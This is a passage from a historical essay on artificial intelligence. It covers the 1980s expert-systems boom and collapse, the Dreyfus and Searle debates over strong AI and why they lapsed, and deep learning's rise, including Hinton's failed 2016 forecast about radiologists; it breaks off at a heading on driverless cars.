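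Governments joined the boom in response to Japan. In 1982 the Japanese trade ministry began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build a new kind of computer for processing knowledge. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) reports that it cost ¥54.15 billion, about $417 million, and employed around 100 young engineers. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor who had pioneered expert systems and co-founded companies that sold AI software, campaigned for an American response. He warned that Japan would overtake the United States in computing as it had in televisions and motorcycles.

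The campaign worked. American companies formed a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC). In 1983 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started the Strategic Computing Initiative, for which it promised Congress military applications and used self-driving vehicles as a test case. Britain's Alvey programme restored the AI funding the government had cut after Lighthill's report, and Europe set up its own programme, ESPRIT.

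### A boom with hardly any forecasts

The expert systems boom depended very little on the belief that machines would soon match humans in general intelligence. In a collection of published forecasts of human-level AI, Muehlhauser found only three by individuals between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three were based on projecting when computing power would reach an estimate of the brain's, and they had little to do with expert systems. Muehlhauser concludes that the excitement of the early 1980s was mainly about narrow tools that could make money.

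The count alone is weak evidence. As Muehlhauser acknowledges, the collection holds the forecasts that were easy for its compilers to find, and he knows of no expert survey on the question between 1972 and 2005. The collection would also miss anything that a salesman told a customer. Purchases are better evidence. Customers paid for programs that configured computers or gave advice on drilling, and for tools to build more of them. Savings like R1's were a reason to invest however far away general intelligence was, so the boom would probably have happened even if everyone involved had thought it was two hundred years away.

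Some promises of the time were much grander and, taken literally, came close to a claim that strong AI, in the loose sense, was a decade away. The jacket of Feigenbaum's 1983 book with Pamela McCorduck, *The Fifth Generation*, promised "artificially intelligent machines that can reason, draw conclusions, make judgments" and even understand speech. The Christian Science Monitor's *The great race* said machines "capable of intelligent reasoning" were due in ten years if all went to schedule. Tohru Moto-oka, the project's titular head, said the computers would take over physical labour and eliminate "distortions in values".

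These claims probably shouldn't be taken literally. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, reviewed the book for The New York Review of Books and pointed out that the project's chances depended on what the words meant. By the standards of Simon and Newell, who had said in the 1950s that machines already thought, there was not much left to do. If "judgment" and "understanding" had their usual meanings, the prospects of full success were "very dim". *Aim of the Project*, by ICOT, the institute that ran the project, describes a narrower goal of logical inference from stored knowledge on many processors at once. ICOT was looking back and had reason to leave out promises it didn't keep. But Shapiro (1992), in *Report*, quotes his own description from ten years earlier, which is nearly as sober. It lists the goals as hardware and software for the main computer applications of the next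 decade, and more prestige for Japan.

The 1982 *Fortune* article is weaker counter-evidence. It opened with the question of whether researchers were on the threshold of a breakthrough that would rank with the Industrial Revolution. The rest described how hard it was to get even simple programs to work, and predicted that it would take many more years for computer "thought" to rise above "the idiot level". Muehlhauser takes the opening for a journalist's hook, which seems right.

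One project, Doug Lenat's Cyc, had a more general aim. MCC funded Lenat's attempt to write down enough everyday knowledge for the program to learn the rest by reading. He estimated that this would take about 2,000 person-years, or two decades for a hundred people.

Some customers also believed more than the evidence supported. In 1984 Roger Schank, an AI researcher at Yale, described meeting a property developer who wanted to build an industrial park just for expert systems companies. The developer thought an expert system contained everything a person knew and behaved "just like a person". Schank replied that nobody knew how to do that yet, and the developer answered, "No, but that's what expert systems are." John McDermott's clients, by contrast, might think vaguely that computers could do anything, but they expected less than he did of a program for their own work. So a few investors may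 have thought they were buying strong AI, but the boom does not seem to have depended on them.

### The warning of 1984

Schank told that story at a panel in Austin, Texas, during the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which by then felt like a trade show. The transcript appeared as McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues' *The Dark Ages of AI* (1985). Its first author, Drew McDermott of Yale, chaired the panel, and John McDermott, who developed R1, was one of the speakers. Drew McDermott described "deep unease" among researchers with more than about four years in the field. He also sketched a worst case, which he did not think likely, in which government programmes and companies all failed within five years and nobody could get money for AI. He said some people were calling this the "AI winter", by analogy with nuclear winter.

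Schank thought trouble was coming because large companies were setting up AI groups faster than universities could train people, and were staffing them with programmers who had read a book or two. He predicted that these groups would produce less than their companies expected, that the companies' presidents would complain to people at the level of the Secretary of Defense, and that government money for research would then disappear too. He also feared that easy money for products was drawing people away from the unsolved scientific problems. Schank ran a university laboratory that competed with companies for staff, so this complaint served his interests. But he also admitted, against his interests, that ten years earlier he had told a colleague he could do what he was promising within ten years, and that he now thought fifty might not be enough.

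The other speakers were calmer. John McDermott argued that disappointed customers would simply become better informed. Ron Ohlander of DARPA expected many failures and a shakeout among the makers of AI machines and software, but thought government funding would probably grow. When someone in the audience asked for examples of expert systems in successful use apart from R1, McDermott named several but admitted he did not know how much the companies outside Digital were using theirs.

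### The collapse

Communications of the ACM holds that the disaster then happened just as Drew McDermott had described it. This is broadly true, but some of the details differ:

| The worst case in 1984 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Strategic Computing collapses because its vehicles fail | DARPA dropped the vehicle at the end of 1987 and moved on to high-performance computing, but the speech recognition work went well |
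| The Fifth Generation goes nowhere and Japan's government leaves computing | The project ended in 1992 and the government backed a successor |
| Every start-up fails | Sales slumped and new funding dried up, but several of the best-known firms lasted into the late 1990s or beyond |
| Large companies lose interest | Many did, and some AI groups carried on under other names |
| Researchers rename their projects | Rule-based software became "business logic" |

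The market for specialised machines collapsed first. Most AI researchers wrote their programs in a language called Lisp, and companies such as Symbolics sold expensive workstations with processors designed to run it quickly. Sun and Apollo sold general-purpose workstations to a much larger market. Their machines cost far less and improved faster, and by 1987 they ran Lisp well enough that there was little reason to buy a specialised one. An industry worth about half a billion dollars disappeared within roughly a year. The collapse is almost no evidence about whether AI worked, since customers could run the same programs on the cheaper machines.

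The software companies had a different problem. Many sold "shells", expert systems without the rules, which customers had to add themselves. Senator points out that collecting the knowledge was the main cost, so customers wanted a finished system for their own trade. Those who did build their own had to hire new experts to maintain a product meant to replace scarce experts. Even a system that worked might save little. One that diagnosed patients, for instance, would do only a small part of a doctor's job.

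Opinions of the Fifth Generation project differed when it ended. *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (Bibel, 1992) praised the project for using logic as a single framework for machines and software, and for its large gains from running many processors in parallel. According to a summary by Watkins, the *New York Times* headline was "'Fifth Generation' Became Japan's Lost Generation", although the article acknowledged that the project had trained hundreds or perhaps thousands of engineers. In South Korea, AI funding and publications rose steadily during the AI winter of the late 1980s and early 1990s, which suggests that the decline elsewhere had local causes as well as technical ones.

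### What insiders knew

John McDermott knew that R1's success depended heavily on a lucky choice of task. He and a colleague had almost started with an older line of Digital computers that had more than ten times as many components and vaguer rules for combining them. He thought that if they had, Digital would probably never have adopted R1. Minsky and Schank knew that expert systems mostly used 20-year-old programming techniques that had become practical because computers were cheaper. An investor who understood either point would have expected fewer successes like R1 and no rapid improvement in the method.

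But all of this was public. McDermott published his account in the AAAI's magazine in 1981, and *Fortune* reported Minsky and Schank's view in 1984. Investors also heard from Feigenbaum, who was at least as eminent in this area and insisted that a few hundred well-chosen rules could equal a professional's judgement. Outsiders had no easy way to decide between them, and R1 did save money. The insiders' main advantage was that they could tell which successes would generalise. They were not much better at predicting the crash, since only Schank among the panel's speakers came close.

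The crash also made people more pessimistic about human-level AI, although it had hardly been promoted during the boom. *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, quotes Rodney Brooks, who became head of MIT's AI laboratory in 1997, as observing that "nobody talks about replicating the full gamut of human intelligence any more". Attendance at AI conferences fell from its peak in 1986 until about 1999. Some of this pessimism was based on evidence, because expert systems had shown how much common sense people use without noticing, and that nobody knew how to write it down. But the failure of Lisp machines and empty expert-system shells was no reason to push back a forecast of human-level AI, because neither had been an attempt to build it.

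## How the debate over strong AI stopped without an answer

The attempt to write down common sense failed, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had been predicting this kind of failure since 1965. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle argued that a program could behave perfectly and still understand nothing. AI researchers argued hard against both men, but from the 1990s most of them lost interest in the debate. By then Dreyfus had proved largely right about hand-written rules, but nobody had refuted Searle or persuaded his opponents.

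### Dreyfus and the problem of relevance

Dreyfus taught philosophy at MIT. According to Brey (2001), the RAND Corporation, a research organisation where his brother Stuart worked, hired him through Stuart to evaluate its AI programme, led by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. His scathing evaluation, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965), compared AI researchers to the alchemists, who had distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt and then spent centuries failing to turn lead into gold.

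His main argument was about relevance. Someone who bets on a horse usually looks at its age, its jockey and its past results. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just had a fight with the owner, and occasionally a fact like that decides the race. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. In everyday situations, indefinitely many facts might turn out to matter.
2. A digital computer can use only facts that it has in the form of separate, definite items.
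3. If it examines every fact that might matter, it never finishes. If it ignores some kinds of fact from the start, it will sometimes miss the one that counts.
4. A second program could pick out the relevant facts, but it would need its own way of telling what is relevant, and so would any program above it, until a programmer stepped in and decided.
5. People escape the problem because they are dimly aware of many things at once, without examining each, and notice the one that matters.
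6. So in everyday situations people will always manage some things that digital computers cannot.

Dreyfus thought language raised a similar problem. A word's meaning depends on its context, but the context is mostly other words, whose meanings also depend on context. A program that had to fix every meaning exactly would need to know the other meanings before it could work out any one of them. People avoid this by leaving meanings vague until they need precision.

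He did not think that computers would fail at everything. He divided intelligent activity into four areas and made a forecast for each, which makes his denial unusually easy to check:

| Area | Dreyfus's examples | His forecast in 1965 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple association | Memory games, word-by-word translation | Computers can do it | They did |
| Everyday, informal activity | Translation in context, riddles, recognising distorted patterns | Beyond any digital computer | Neural networks running on digital computers do all three |
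| Simple formal systems | Noughts and crosses, checkers, easy logic | Computers can do it | They did |
| Complex formal systems | Chess, go, hard planning problems | Computers can do a little of it | Programs beat the best players at chess and go |

In 1972 Dreyfus expanded the paper into a book. Its later edition, *What Computers Still Can't Do*, attributes the field's optimism to four assumptions: that the brain works like a set of switches, that the mind works by applying rules to pieces of information, that people can put all knowledge into formal rules, and that the world consists of separate facts. An engineer trying to build a machine that matches people needs only the last two, because the machine could work differently from people. Evidence about brains or minds would therefore not have been enough to rule out such a machine.

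### What AI researchers replied

Newell and Simon criticised Dreyfus's paper vigorously. Seymour Papert, Minsky's colleague at MIT, drafted a book-length rebuttal. He was openly contemptuous in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968). He said that his maiden aunt Agatha held the same opinions as Dreyfus and expressed them just as well.

Some of his arguments were good. He complained that whenever one procedure failed, Dreyfus concluded that none could succeed. For instance, Dreyfus wrote as if a computer could find an item in a long list only by checking every entry. But if the list is alphabetical, a program can find one entry among a million in about 20 steps by repeatedly halving the list. Showing that one procedure would take too long therefore doesn't prove that the task is impossible, because someone may think of a better one.

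Papert also pointed out that Dreyfus drew conclusions about every possible digital computer from the "puny machines" of the first decade, without asking whether one with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do better. This now looks like Papert's most important objection. He was also right that introspection is a poor guide to engineering. Playing chess doesn't feel like following a program, but we can infer little from that about how a machine has to play, or even how the brain does.

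Papert was less convincing on the state of the field. He answered Dreyfus's charge that AI was stagnating by saying there was "no stagnation", and noted that a computer had beaten Dreyfus at chess while one of his papers was in press. But chess has exact rules, and Dreyfus's main argument was about situations without them. For the next two decades, attempts to give computers common sense by writing it down went badly, as Dreyfus would have expected. Papert showed that Dreyfus had not proved his impossibility claim, but he had no working program to show that the claim was false. Dreyfus himself had conceded that nobody could set a limit on how closely clever programming might approximate human results.

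### Searle's Chinese Room

A machine that coped with everyday life would have refuted Dreyfus, but Searle's argument starts by assuming that such a machine exists. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) argued against what he called *strong AI*, the claims that a computer with the right program literally understands and that the program explains how people understand. He did not object to *weak AI*, the use of computers as a tool for studying the mind.

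His example was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives badly burnt, and he storms out without paying. The program held a description of what normally happens in restaurants, so it could answer that the man didn't eat the hamburger, even though the story doesn't state this.

Searle then imagined himself locked in a room doing the program's work. He knows no Chinese. People pass him sheets of Chinese writing, and he has a rulebook in English that tells him which Chinese symbols to hand back, identifying them only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the sheets contain stories and questions, and what he hands back are answers. The rules are so good that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. Yet he doesn't understand a word. The argument has three steps:

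1. A program operates on symbols only by their form.
2. A person can carry out any such program without learning what the symbols mean.
3. So carrying out a program is never enough, by itself, for understanding.

Searle thought that brains were machines that could think, and that an artificial machine might think too if it had the same causal powers, perhaps even with a different chemistry. But he denied that a program could supply those powers. He wrote that a computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet, and saw no more reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand.

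The comparison with a simulated rainstorm, which makes nothing wet, can't settle the debate, because a simulated calculation still produces a real sum. The two sides disagreed about whether understanding is more like rain or more like arithmetic.

### The replies to Searle

Searle presented the argument to AI researchers before he published it, and he recorded six replies and the universities where he heard them.

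The *systems reply* is that the man is part of a system that also includes the rulebook, the paper and the stored symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise everything and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders could say that his memory now holds two systems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle replied that the two are nothing alike, since the English one knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers and the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which. He also thought defenders of the reply would have to accept that a stomach understands, because one can describe digestion as information processing too.

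Searle and the defenders of the systems reply each rely on an intuition that the other side doesn't share. Searle said the systems reply begs the question, and he was partly right, because its only evidence that anything in the room understands is that the answers are good. But his own answer has a similar gap. A person understands English although no single neuron does, so one component's failure to understand proves little about the whole. If the man memorises the rules, the system becomes part of him, but that doesn't show that he would be aware of everything it did.

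According to the *robot reply*, the room lacks a connection with the world. If the computer were in a robot with a camera and limbs, its symbols would be about the things the robot saw and handled. Searle noted that this concedes that manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding. He then imagined himself inside the robot. The camera's signals would reach him as more Chinese symbols, and some of the symbols he handed out would move the robot's legs, but he would not know either fact. This is a good answer if meaning has to be something the man can detect, but it is weaker if a symbol's meaning depends on its causes and history, because the symbol could then have meaning even if the man knew nothing about them.

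The *brain simulator reply* supposes that the program copies the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle replaced the neurons with water pipes and had the man open and close valves according to the rulebook. The right answers come out, but neither the man nor the plumbing understands Chinese. Searle concluded that the simulation copies the pattern of firing but leaves out the causal powers needed for understanding. He never said which powers those are or how anyone could test a machine for them, which is probably the largest gap in his position. He called it an empirical question whether other materials could produce a mind, but offered no experiment that would answer it.

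Others proposed combining all three replies in a robot with a simulated brain and fully human behaviour. Searle agreed that it would be rational, even irresistible, to believe that such a robot had a mind, as long as we knew nothing else about it. But he thought we would drop that belief once we learned that a formal program accounted for the robot's behaviour.

He dealt with the remaining two replies briefly. One was that we know other people's minds only by their behaviour. He said that the question was what we attribute to them, not how we know it. The other was that future machines might be more than digital computers. He said he had no argument against such machines, but strong AI, as he had defined it, was a claim about digital computers.

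### Two different questions

Dreyfus's argument is about what a certain kind of machine can do, while Searle's is about whether a capable machine has a mind. Dreyfus wrote in 1965 that the only question worth discussing for the moment was how far a digital computer could show simple intelligent behaviour. He set aside whether a robot could fall in love, and whether we should call it conscious if it did. Papert, who agreed with Dreyfus about very little, accepted this framing and complained that people kept slipping from one issue to the other in conversation.

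A machine that did everything people do would therefore refute Dreyfus but not Searle. Even if Dreyfus had been right that digital computers could never cope with ordinary life, a limited program might still have understood the few things it dealt with, in which case Searle would have been wrong.

Evidence also affects the two arguments differently. Each AI failure at translation or common sense made Dreyfus's position more likely to be true, and each success made it less likely. Searle had already granted that a machine could perform perfectly, so once debate over his argument had stalled, further progress in AI could not restart it.

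### How the field moved on

From the 1990s AI researchers concentrated on tasks with a measurable error rate, such as recognising speech or handwriting, and on statistical methods that improved with more data. In *New developments in the philosophy of AI* (2016), the philosopher Vincent Müller describes how this changed the field's relation to the study of the mind. Until the 1980s, he writes, people saw AI and cognitive science as two parts of the same project. Cognitive scientists would find out how people think, AI researchers would test the theories by building them, and philosophy supplied the shared assumption that thinking is computation on symbols. The two fields then grew apart. Cognitive scientists stopped assuming that thought must consist of processing symbols and turned to experiments. AI advanced through faster computers, more data and a focus on narrower problems that researchers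 could solve, and Müller saw no great new insight behind the advance.

Successful AI research often went by other names, such as machine learning, so the name "artificial intelligence" was left for long-term visions and problems that nobody could solve. Müller quotes a remark from about 1970, known as Larry Tesler's theorem, that "intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet".

*Philosophy of AI* (Müller, 2023) distinguishes *classical AI* from *technical AI*. Classical AI is a research programme to create computer-based agents that have intelligence, and Searle's strong AI belongs to this tradition. Technical AI is a set of computer science methods for perception, planning, learning and so on. A researcher can spend a career on technical AI without any opinion about minds, and from the 1990s many did. Müller also remarks that there are very few surveys of the philosophy of AI and no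 recent ones, as one would expect if interest had faded.

People who objected to this change spread the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) because the old term no longer implied what they meant. The physicist Mark Gubrud had used the new term in 1997, but it caught on only after about 2002, when a small group including Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg adopted it. Müller describes them as a minority who wanted the field to return to the classical ambition while keeping the technical methods. They have held their own conferences since 2008. But AGI revived only part of the old programme. Its usual definitions are about what a system can do, and few of its advocates have promised, as Newell and Simon once did, that their machines would explain human thought.

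By 2021, even philosophers who worked on AI could leave out the dispute over strong AI. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) ask what the outputs of a neural network mean, a subject very close to Searle's, but they say at the start that they are not interested in the debate between strong and weak AI. They report that the engineers they approached were friendly, but that those at the leading companies treated philosophy as "at best, lunchtime entertainment". The typical engineer, in what they admit is a caricature, wants to lower error rates and does not care whether a program that detects malignant moles is "really" doing so in any deeper sense.

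### Why the debate lapsed

Four explanations for why the debate stopped are worth comparing: one side refuted the other, the two sides ran out of arguments, funding ended, or researchers moved on to other topics.

Refutation partly explains why the dispute over Dreyfus's claims stopped. In 2007 he said that he had won and that his opponents had given up, which is fair as far as hand-written rules are concerned. Refutation doesn't explain why the debate over Searle's argument stopped. Cappelen and Dever mention a very large literature on whether the argument is sound, and Müller was still reconstructing its premises in 2023. If somebody had found a decisive error in the argument, or a decisive defence of it, later writers would have cited that and stopped arguing about it.

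The debate over the Chinese Room certainly became repetitive, and Searle's first paper already contained most of the arguments that people still make. Exhaustion may explain why people have low expectations of a solution. But it doesn't explain why AI researchers stopped arguing while philosophers carried on, because AI researchers had always been able to ignore the literature without first getting tired of it.

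The debate lapsed after the crash of the late 1980s, but lack of money was probably not the main cause. The crash gave researchers good reason to promise modest products and avoid talk of thinking machines, which probably helps to explain why AGI became a minority label. But if lack of money had been the main cause, interest in Searle's question should have returned when funding did, and Cappelen and Dever met with indifference at some of the best-funded laboratories in history.

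The remaining explanation, that the field changed the subject, fits the evidence best. Searle's argument mattered to his opponents because it attacked something they claimed. Newell and Simon had said that their programs had the same kind of cognition as people, and classical AI presented its programs as theories of the mind. Researchers who only want fewer errors in speech recognition make no such claim, so they can accept Searle's whole argument without changing their code. Without answering Searle's argument, the field gave up the position he had attacked, partly because symbolic theories of the mind had led to disappointing programs and partly because statistical methods worked without any theory of the mind.

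So the end of the debate is weak evidence about whether strong AI, in Searle's sense, is possible. Researchers stopped discussing it for reasons that would have been equally good whether or not computers could have minds.

### What learning from data changed

Müller writes that from about 2015 deep neural networks improved dramatically at translation, speech, vision, games and producing text. Several of these tasks are in an area that Dreyfus thought no digital computer could handle. This progress counts against his view, supports it or leaves it untouched, depending on which of his claims one considers.

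Dreyfus was right that people would not capture everyday skill by writing down facts and rules. The successful systems learned from examples, and he had said in 1965 that people usually acquire such skills the same way, without using rules. He had also quoted Shannon's idea of a computer whose components have no simple jobs of their own, which describes a neural network fairly well.

Dreyfus was wrong that the task needed something other than a digital computer. A neural network running on ordinary processors performs a long series of exact arithmetical operations. It doesn't store facts as separate items such as "this horse is allergic to goldenrod", but each operation is as definite as any in Newell and Simon's programs. Dreyfus had assumed that a machine that works in definite steps must also have definite, separate pieces of knowledge. In 1968 Papert called a similar inference a pun,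 because a symbol can be exact while the quantity it stands for is uncertain.

Dreyfus came close to seeing this when he accepted that a digital computer could in principle simulate any physical system, including a brain. He dismissed the idea because nobody knew the brain's equations, and because solving even the simplest of them would take far too long. Neural networks do not simulate a brain in that sense, but they faced similar obstacles. Training removed the first, since nobody has to know the right numbers in advance, and faster processors removed the second. Papert's question about a computer a million times larger turned out to be the right one. The procedure that worked descends from the perceptron, which Papert helped to discredit a year after his reply to Dreyfus.

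Dreyfus's later claim, that human skill depends on having a body, a situation and needs of one's own, is harder to judge. Language models have produced much of the same behaviour without any of these, so the claim is false as a limit on machines' use of language, though it may still be true of people. The models also learn from text written by people with bodies and needs, and may have indirectly picked up some of what those people learned from having them.

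In the 1980s the Dreyfus brothers saw neural networks as a rival to the approach they had attacked. They described two visions of the computer from the early 1950s, one as a system for manipulating mental symbols and the other as a means of modelling the brain. They preferred the second, but warned that a trained network might learn accidental features of its examples instead of the real structure of the task. This concern has lasted longer than the rest of the dispute because researchers can test it by giving a system problems unlike those it learned from.

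Learning from data weakened Searle's argument much less. A language model running on a computer is a program, so a man could carry out its arithmetic by hand. A model with 100 billion connections needs roughly 200 billion additions and multiplications for each word, which would take him more than 6,000 years at one per second. That length of time makes it harder to trust any intuition about what the man would understand, but it doesn't show that the system understands, and Searle's conclusion never depended on speed.

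The source of the rulebook did change. In the original story programmers write it, whereas a language model's rules come from an enormous record of how people use words. That difference can matter on *externalist* theories of meaning, which hold that what a symbol is about depends partly on things outside the system that uses it. Cappelen and Dever give the example of an imaginary network that gives a bank's customer a credit score of 550. Nothing in its arithmetic is specific to credit, and the same network, trained on other data, might have predicted people's favourite films. They suggest that the output can be about creditworthiness because of the system's causal history, which includes training on scores by human assessors. Searle could agree with them about everything the network does and still answer that the meaning is only in the minds of the people who built and use the system.

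### What people now mean by understanding

The current dispute over whether language models understand mixes these questions together, and part of it concerns ability. *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (Chauvet, 2018) describes a test by the computer scientist Hector Levesque that was meant to require common sense. The machine reads that a trophy would not fit in a suitcase because "it" was too big, and has to say whether "it" was the trophy or the suitcase. Changing "big" to "small" reverses the answer. Language models now answer such questions easily, so anyone who took the test as the measure of understanding should say that the models understand.

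Many people would rather say that the test was too easy, which is reasonable if they can name a harder one. Quattrociocchi and colleagues do so when they demand reliable performance in unfamiliar conditions, a demand close to the Dreyfus brothers' worry about accidental features. A model that answers correctly because it has learned how objects fit into containers should cope with strange objects and odd phrasing, while one that has learned which words usually go together should fail more often as the examples become less familiar. Which of these a model has learned is an empirical question, and the answer may differ from one subject to another.

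Quattrociocchi and colleagues' other objection, that statistical approximation is not intelligence itself, is the same kind as Searle's. A chatbot's bad mistake doesn't support Searle, nor does a brilliant proof refute him, but calling both objections a lack of "understanding" makes it seem otherwise.

### A thirty-year cycle?

Chauvet argues that these disputes return about every thirty years, with peaks around 1958, 1988 and 2018. In each round, dramatic successes lead to large claims, philosophers attack the claims, and unexpected difficulties follow. He places the perceptron and Newell and Simon's programs in the first round, with Dreyfus as the chief critic. In the second, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks could not account for the structure of thought. They held that anyone who can think one thought can also think others built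 from the same parts, and that nothing in a network guaranteed this. The third round followed the success of deep learning. Gary Marcus listed ten of its weaknesses, including its need for large amounts of data and its poor handling of cause and effect.

The resemblances are real, but the period is doubtful. Chauvet gets his first peak by dating Dreyfus's critique to 1958, but it appeared in 1965, which makes the gaps between peaks 23 and 30 years. Searle's paper of 1980 and the *Lighthill Report* of 1973 fall between the peaks, although both were at least as influential as much of what Chauvet includes. Three peaks would be little evidence for a regular cycle even if they were evenly spaced, particularly when the last is the year in which Chauvet was writing. He also says that an AI winter generally follows the exchanges, but none followed those of 2018.

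A simpler explanation is that the objections return whenever a new method leads people to make stronger claims, because nobody fully answered them the last time. This explanation doesn't require a fixed interval between rounds of the debate, and it allows for some objections to lose their force, as the one about everyday language has. Chauvet himself notes that the debate moved from how people and machines process information to which design best explains the mind, and then to the effects of AI on society.

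### Which claims need an answer

Most forecasts of AGI do not depend on whether Searle was right. OpenAI's charter and the surveys of AI researchers both define their targets by the work that machines can do. A person could expect machines to do all of that work by 2030 and still believe that they will never understand language. The same is true of most warnings about dangerous abilities, because a program that can break into a power station's computers is a threat whether or not it has a mind.

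Some uses of AI require an explanation of what the outputs mean, even if they don't require a theory of minds. Cappelen and Dever discuss Eric Loomis, whom an American judge sent to prison for six years, partly because a program called COMPAS had rated him a high risk for reoffending. If the program's output is only a number, somebody has to explain what entitles a court to read it as a statement about Loomis. It is hard to attribute that statement to the programmer, who has never heard of Loomis, or to the judge, who may not know how the program reached its result.

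Other claims depend directly on Searle's question, such as the claims that a chatbot literally understands its users, that it can suffer, and that a language model explains how people think. Better test scores do little to support these claims unless one already accepts that the right performance, or the right program, is enough for a mind. In 2016, Müller expected concern about powerful future systems to force researchers back to the classical questions about minds and computation, and they would have to start with claims like these.

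The same applies to some denials. A critic who says that language models cannot be generally intelligent because they only manipulate symbols is taking Searle's side in an unfinished argument. The critic also extends Searle's argument too far, since the room in his thought experiment gave perfect answers. If the critic means that the models will fail at certain tasks, the claim needs a list of tasks and a date, as Dreyfus's did.

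## Deep learning's first boom, 2012 to 2021

In the next boom, several prominent people did predict when machines would be able to do specific tasks. Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of deep learning, said in 2016 that neural networks would soon read medical scans better than radiologists, and carmakers promised driverless cars by about 2020. These were not forecasts of general intelligence, but like many forecasts of AGI, they were predictions about real-world performance based on test results.

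### How learning from data won

In the 1970s Fred Jelinek's group at IBM largely stopped writing grammar rules for speech recognition and instead used a large body of text to estimate how likely each word was to follow another. Communications of the ACM reports that the best source was 100 million words of legal documents, which IBM had transcribed while defending itself in an antitrust case. By about 1992 statistical methods like this had displaced hand-written rules in language research.

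Neural networks took longer, because nobody had a good way to train one with several layers. In 1986 Hinton and two colleagues popularised a method called *backpropagation*. The network makes a guess, and the program measures the error and works backwards through the layers to find how much each connection contributed to it. It then adjusts every connection slightly:

new strength = old strength − step size × (change in error per unit change in strength)

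Suppose strengthening a connection by 0.01 would raise the error by 0.002. Dividing the change in error by the change in strength gives 0.2. The program multiplies this by a step size of 0.1 and weakens the connection by the result, 0.02. Training repeats this over a huge number of examples. By 1996 commercial machines were using a Bell Labs network to read the digits on cheques, but neural networks remained marginal until the 2010s, when there was enough data and computing power for much larger ones.

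The turning point was the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. Entries usually relied on visual features that researchers had designed by hand, such as patterns of edges. Hinton and two of his students in Toronto entered a deep network that learned its own features from 1.2 million labelled photographs. The right answer was missing from its top five guesses 15.3% of the time, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Within a few years nearly all the leading entries were deep networks, and by 2015 the best had an error rate below 4%. People often called this better than human, based on the 5.1% error rate of a single researcher who had practised for the test.

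### How it came to be called AI

In 2012 most people working on these systems called their field "machine learning", and businesses talked about "big data". Google bought Hinton's small company in 2013 and, in 2014, DeepMind, a London start-up that openly aimed at general intelligence. Facebook hired Yann LeCun, who had worked on the Bell Labs network, to run a new AI laboratory. In 2015 the consulting firm Gartner dropped "big data" from its annual chart of emerging technologies and added "machine learning". In 2018 Google renamed its research division Google AI.

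The science fiction writer Ted Chiang has suggested that "applied statistics" would have been a better name than artificial intelligence. According to a reply in *Communications of the ACM*, the methods that dominated AI from the 1960s to the 1980s owed nothing to statistics. So people were now using the old name for different methods, and they still associated it with the founders' ambitions. This made an improvement in sorting photographs sound like a step towards a thinking machine. It might have been one, but the name was no evidence of that.

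### Hinton and the radiologists

Hinton told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, or ten at most, according to *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

He was largely right about reading images, and Knowable Magazine credits him with foreseeing software that matches or exceeds physicians' performance. Mousa reports in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that in 2017 a network called CheXNet, trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays, detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists. But most of these models look for one condition in one kind of scan. Their accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from another hospital, and one model labels surgical staples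 as bleeding.

Hinton was wrong about the occupation. The number of active radiologists in the United States grew by about 10% over the decade, and their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. Residency alone often takes five or six years, so the present shortage would be much worse if medical schools had followed his advice.

In June 2026 Hinton gave two reasons for his mistake, in Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026). One was that demand for health care is elastic, so doctors order more scans when reading them becomes cheaper. The other was that he had based his idea of a radiologist on one former student, who did not particularly like people and spent all his time interpreting scans.

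Mousa cites a study of three hospitals in 2012, in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. If software did all of that work instantly and the other work on each case stayed the same, a radiologist could handle about 56% more cases. Hospitals would then need 36% fewer radiologists if the number of cases stayed constant, but just as many as before if it rose by 56%. American use of imaging per insured patient rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008, after hospitals replaced film with digital images, although other improvements in scanning contributed. Even perfect software might therefore leave the profession about the same size. The result would be different for radiologists who, like Hinton's student, work remotely and do little except read scans.

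Hinton's explanation leaves out payment and insurance rules. Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Many malpractice insurers refuse to cover diagnoses that software makes alone, because one faulty program could harm many patients. These obstacles would remain for a while even if the models were flawless.

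His later accounts also soften what he said. In 2025 he told the *New York Times* that he had meant only image analysis, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*. But his advice to stop training radiologists applied to the whole job. In 2026 he recalled making the remark in a hospital lecture, not as a public statement, though he may have been thinking of another talk. He still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, but no longer gives a date.

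The forecasters mistook a task for a job. John Mongan, a radiologist who also works on AI, says in The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Premature Autopsy* that they understood computer vision but did not really understand radiology. The forecast was based partly on evidence, since Hinton would probably not have made it without the striking results in image recognition. But he relied on one acquaintance for the step from images to employment. Nothing suggests that he needed a financial motive to make that mistake.

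### Driverless cars

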